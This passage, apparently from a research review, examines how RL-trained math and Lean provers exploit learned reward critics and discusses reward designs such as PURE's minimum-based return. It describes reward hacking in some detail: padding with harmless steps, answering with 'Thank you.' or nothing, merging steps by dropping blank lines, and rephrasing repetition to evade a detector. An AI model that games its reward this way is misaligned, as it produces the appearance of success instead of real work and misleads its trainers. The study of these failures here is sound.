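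Milikic and colleagues don't describe the invalid proofs that their evaluators accepted late in training, so the paper doesn't show whether those proofs relied on a recurring trick. Invented lemma names would be one place to look, given the `orderOf_conj` example. Milikic and colleagues also measured each evaluator only on the prover trained with it. Having each evaluator score the other provers' attempts would help separate the explanations. Several evaluators should do worse on the same proofs if failures had become harder to recognize in general, whereas one evaluator should do much worse than the others if a prover had learned its weaknesses. The prover trained on Lean alone would be a useful control, because its training didn't reward exploiting any evaluator.

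False positives don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the reward came from unit tests that accepted some incorrect programs. The share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and fell slightly in the third. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat the errors. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which wrong answers earned a reward if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

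Most of the EPFL conditions have only one training run. The two cascade runs differ by 0.5 points in pass@1, which suggests that ModernBERT's loss of 5.4 points is real. But both runs used the best evaluator, so they are weak evidence of how much results vary between runs with a worse one. Milikic and colleagues kept the evaluators fixed throughout training. They suggest updating them between training cycles with the Lean verdicts that hybrid training collects, but haven't tested this.

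### A useful order with a harmful threshold

ModernBERT's AUROC of 0.862 means it usually scored a valid proof above an invalid one, but it was still harmful as a reward. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the hybrid reward depends on which side of the threshold they fall. An evaluator that gave every valid proof 0.9 and every invalid one 0.7 would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would also reward every invalid proof.

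Changing the threshold can therefore improve the reward without affecting the ranking. Raising the one-token model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.86 cut its false-positive rate on the benchmark from 41% to 24%. Milikic and colleagues used the higher threshold when that model served as the reward but left ModernBERT's at 0.5, so a different threshold might have made ModernBERT less harmful. The one-token model's false-positive rate still doubled during training, even with the higher threshold.

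The 0.862 AUROC probably also overstates how well ModernBERT can rank attempts at the same theorem. Milikic and colleagues calculated it over both problem sets together, and 61.7% of the MiniF2F attempts were valid compared with 9.0% of the ProofNet ones. An evaluator that gave every MiniF2F attempt the same score and every ProofNet attempt a lower one would have an AUROC of about 0.76, but it would be useless for choosing among attempts at one theorem. The ranking replay would have tested this directly, but it didn't include ModernBERT.

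## Summed step scores as reward: the PURE experiments

The EPFL evaluators give each proof a single score. A critic can also score every step, but a training update then needs a rule for turning those scores into a return, the amount of reward credited to each step. The usual rule adds the scores from that step to the end. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training collapsed within 25 updates under this rule. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead.

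In the PURE experiments, models solve competition problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and no proof assistant checks the steps. The results still matter for provers because a critic's tactic scores could be used in a policy-gradient update in the same way, and the failure comes mostly from summing the scores.

### A critic for every step

A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K, a dataset of individual steps that people had judged for correctness. The model should score correct steps above zero and incorrect ones below. A blank line marks the end of a step.

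The critic worked well for ranking. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, a single answer from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was correct 42.4% of the time. Choosing the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and choosing the answer the critic ranked highest raised it to 62.6%. Cheng and colleagues ranked answers by a close approximation to their lowest step score. Developers often do this because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues suspected that training went wrong because it used the sum of the step scores instead.

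### Why a sum rewards padding

The summed return for step t of an n-step solution is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where r_i is the critic's score for step i and γ discounts later scores. With γ = 1, three correct steps scored 0.9 earn 2.7 in total, while ten mediocre steps scored 0.3 earn 3.0. The update therefore favors the ten mediocre steps, and an eleventh would earn another 0.3.

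Cheng and colleagues give an example of a response from training that has three planning steps, which they call thinking, followed by six solving steps. The last column of the table applies their minimum rule exactly.

| Step | Critic's score | Summed return | Minimum-based return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
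| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the summed returns make all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that scored well. The whole response receives 2.54 despite its four bad steps. It would have received 2.71 by stopping after the third step, and even more by continuing to think.

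The model learned to do this. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings such as "Convert Cotangent Terms to Tangent Terms". In the last step, it explained that adding the earlier results gives the final value, but it never calculated that value.

This can happen even when the critic is accurate. A sensible plan is a correct step, and the critic scored it as one. The flaw is in what the training measures, as with Reap's step count.

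### The minimum-based return

If w is the step with the lowest score, PURE defines the return as

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues implement this by transforming the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

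$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The fraction gives the lowest score the largest weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and every other step gets zero, so an ordinary sum with γ = 1 produces the minimum-based return. At T = 0.1, the temperature used in training, the first five steps in the table get about −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

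The rule removes the advantage of padding in the earlier example. Ten steps scored 0.3 each have equal weights, so each transformed score is 0.03 and the total is 0.3. For three steps scored 0.9 each, the total is 0.9.

Using the minimum step score instead of the sum also bounds the returns. If scores run from −1 to 1, the minimum stays in that range, while the undiscounted sum over 50 steps can be anywhere from −50 to 50, and its range widens as solutions get longer. Cheng and colleagues argue that bounded returns help keep training stable.

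### Accuracy under the different rewards

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight responses per problem. They compared the critic's scores with a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A third version used the critic's scores on every problem and added the verifiable reward on a random tenth.

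The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The minimum rule was applied to all the critic's scores here.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verifiable reward only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Critic only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Critic, plus verifiable reward on a tenth of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

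With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding a few verifiable rewards did not counteract the effect of summing, and training still collapsed at step 25.

Under the minimum rule, the critic alone did about as well as the verifiable reward. Its one-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be an error, because the five benchmark scores listed for that run average 48.3%, not 49.3%. The critic had a clearer advantage in speed, as runs that used it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. This comparison doesn't count the human labelling used to train the critic.

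Combining the two rewards gave the best average for all three models. The largest gain, 5.0 points over the verifiable reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points came from solving nine more problems on AMC 2023, which has only 40. The table also reports the best checkpoint from each run, so it doesn't show anything that went wrong later.

### Hacking under the minimum rule

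In every run that used only the critic for reward, the model eventually hacked it, even with the minimum rule. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, this happened at step 270, when the critic's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun answering problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

Cheng and colleagues blame the critic's architecture. It scores each step without access to later steps, so a harmless opening gets the same score even when nothing follows it. The minimum rule probably adds to the problem. Another step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a single step that is sure to score well is safer than a real attempt at a hard problem.

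The baseline caused another failure. An early version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses at every step, which penalized long solutions. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total transformed score of 0.6. After subtraction, a three-step solution scores 0.3 and an eight-step solution scores −0.2. The model responded by leaving out blank lines, so the critic scored its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length.

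Adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable but didn't prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the critic's scores on Qwen2.5-7B, the model began producing long, repetitive responses at step 361. These still ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them, and training collapsed by step 365. Giving zero reward to responses caught by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

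Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained one critic on PRM800K with its human labels and another on the same solutions without the labels. Policies hacked both critics, but hacked the one trained without labels less often and less severely.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on the share of steps the critic marked correct. If three of five steps are correct, the share is 60%, but adding 15 trivial correct steps raises it to 90%. Their model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, and this reward gave the worst results of the four they compared. Under the minimum rule, such padding would not raise the reward, because the two wrong steps would still be there.

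Another reward in the PURE experiments divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model then put its entire solution into one step. Reap's prover similarly packed several tactics into one action.

### From thinking steps to tactics

No formal-proving experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a prover on a learned score for each step. In the closest experiments, Milikic and colleagues mixed Lean's verdicts with a reward that scores whole proofs, while Kim and Yun rewarded individual tactics based on Lean's error reports. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) also takes its step rewards from Lean, based on whether a tactic applies and how many goals remain.

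A suitable critic may already exist. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents Leibniz, a model that reads a Lean proof state and an informal proposal for the next step, then rates the proposal for logic, clarity and fit with the proof state. Given a correct and a flawed proposal for the same state, it ranked the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. Its developers leave training a prover with it to future work. A clear, true but useless proposal could score well on two of the three ratings, just as a thinking step could.

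Any implication of PURE for tactic-level critics is therefore an inference. Harmless tactics could earn reward the way thinking steps do, for example by introducing the useless assumptions described earlier, restating an assumption, or unfolding a definition.

Provers already write padding without being rewarded for it. Kim and Yun print a failed proof that STP-Lean wrote before their training, which ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption` after no goals are left. If a critic scored each copy as a harmless step, summed rewards would encourage more of them.

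*Cliff* (2026) gives a condition that prevents this kind of padding in failed attempts. Its method rewards the part of a solution before the first mistake. In a failed attempt, each token in that part gets an advantage of

$$\lambda A - b,$$

where A is the advantage of a correct solution before the baseline b is subtracted, and λ sets how much credit the valid part of a failed solution gets. If this is positive, the model can gain by making the valid part longer. With A = 1, b = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, every extra token gains 0.25. With λ = 0, it loses 0.05, and the main experiments use that setting. The cost is that a failed attempt then gets no credit for real progress before its mistake.

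Kim and Yun's rewards meet a similar condition, because a legal tactic in a failed proof always has a negative advantage. The average length of their proofs stayed stable during training. But their rewards depend on Lean's errors, and a learned critic could give the same tactics positive scores.

The minimum rule might not work as well for provers as it did in PURE. Cheng and colleagues' critic scores each step for correctness, so every step of a good solution should score high. A critic that estimates the chance of success should give low scores early in a hard proof and higher ones as the proof progresses. If the states in a successful proof score 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the minimum is 0.1. An attempt that only adds useless assumptions and stays at 0.1 has the same minimum, so the rule can't distinguish the two.

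Rewarding changes in the score, as potential-based shaping does, avoids this. In informal mathematics, *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) found that rewarding the change in a partial solution's estimated usefulness gave steadier improvement than two rewards based on step or value scores.

A prover also has an advantage over PURE because Lean rejects an empty proof immediately and can check every attempt, while PURE could check only attempts on the tenth of its problems with known answers. But PURE's summed runs collapsed even with verifiable rewards, which suggests that adding Lean's verdicts won't help much if the step scores can outweigh them.

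A search guided by the same critic would waste expansions on harmless tactics, but it would not make the prover more likely to write them on the next theorem.
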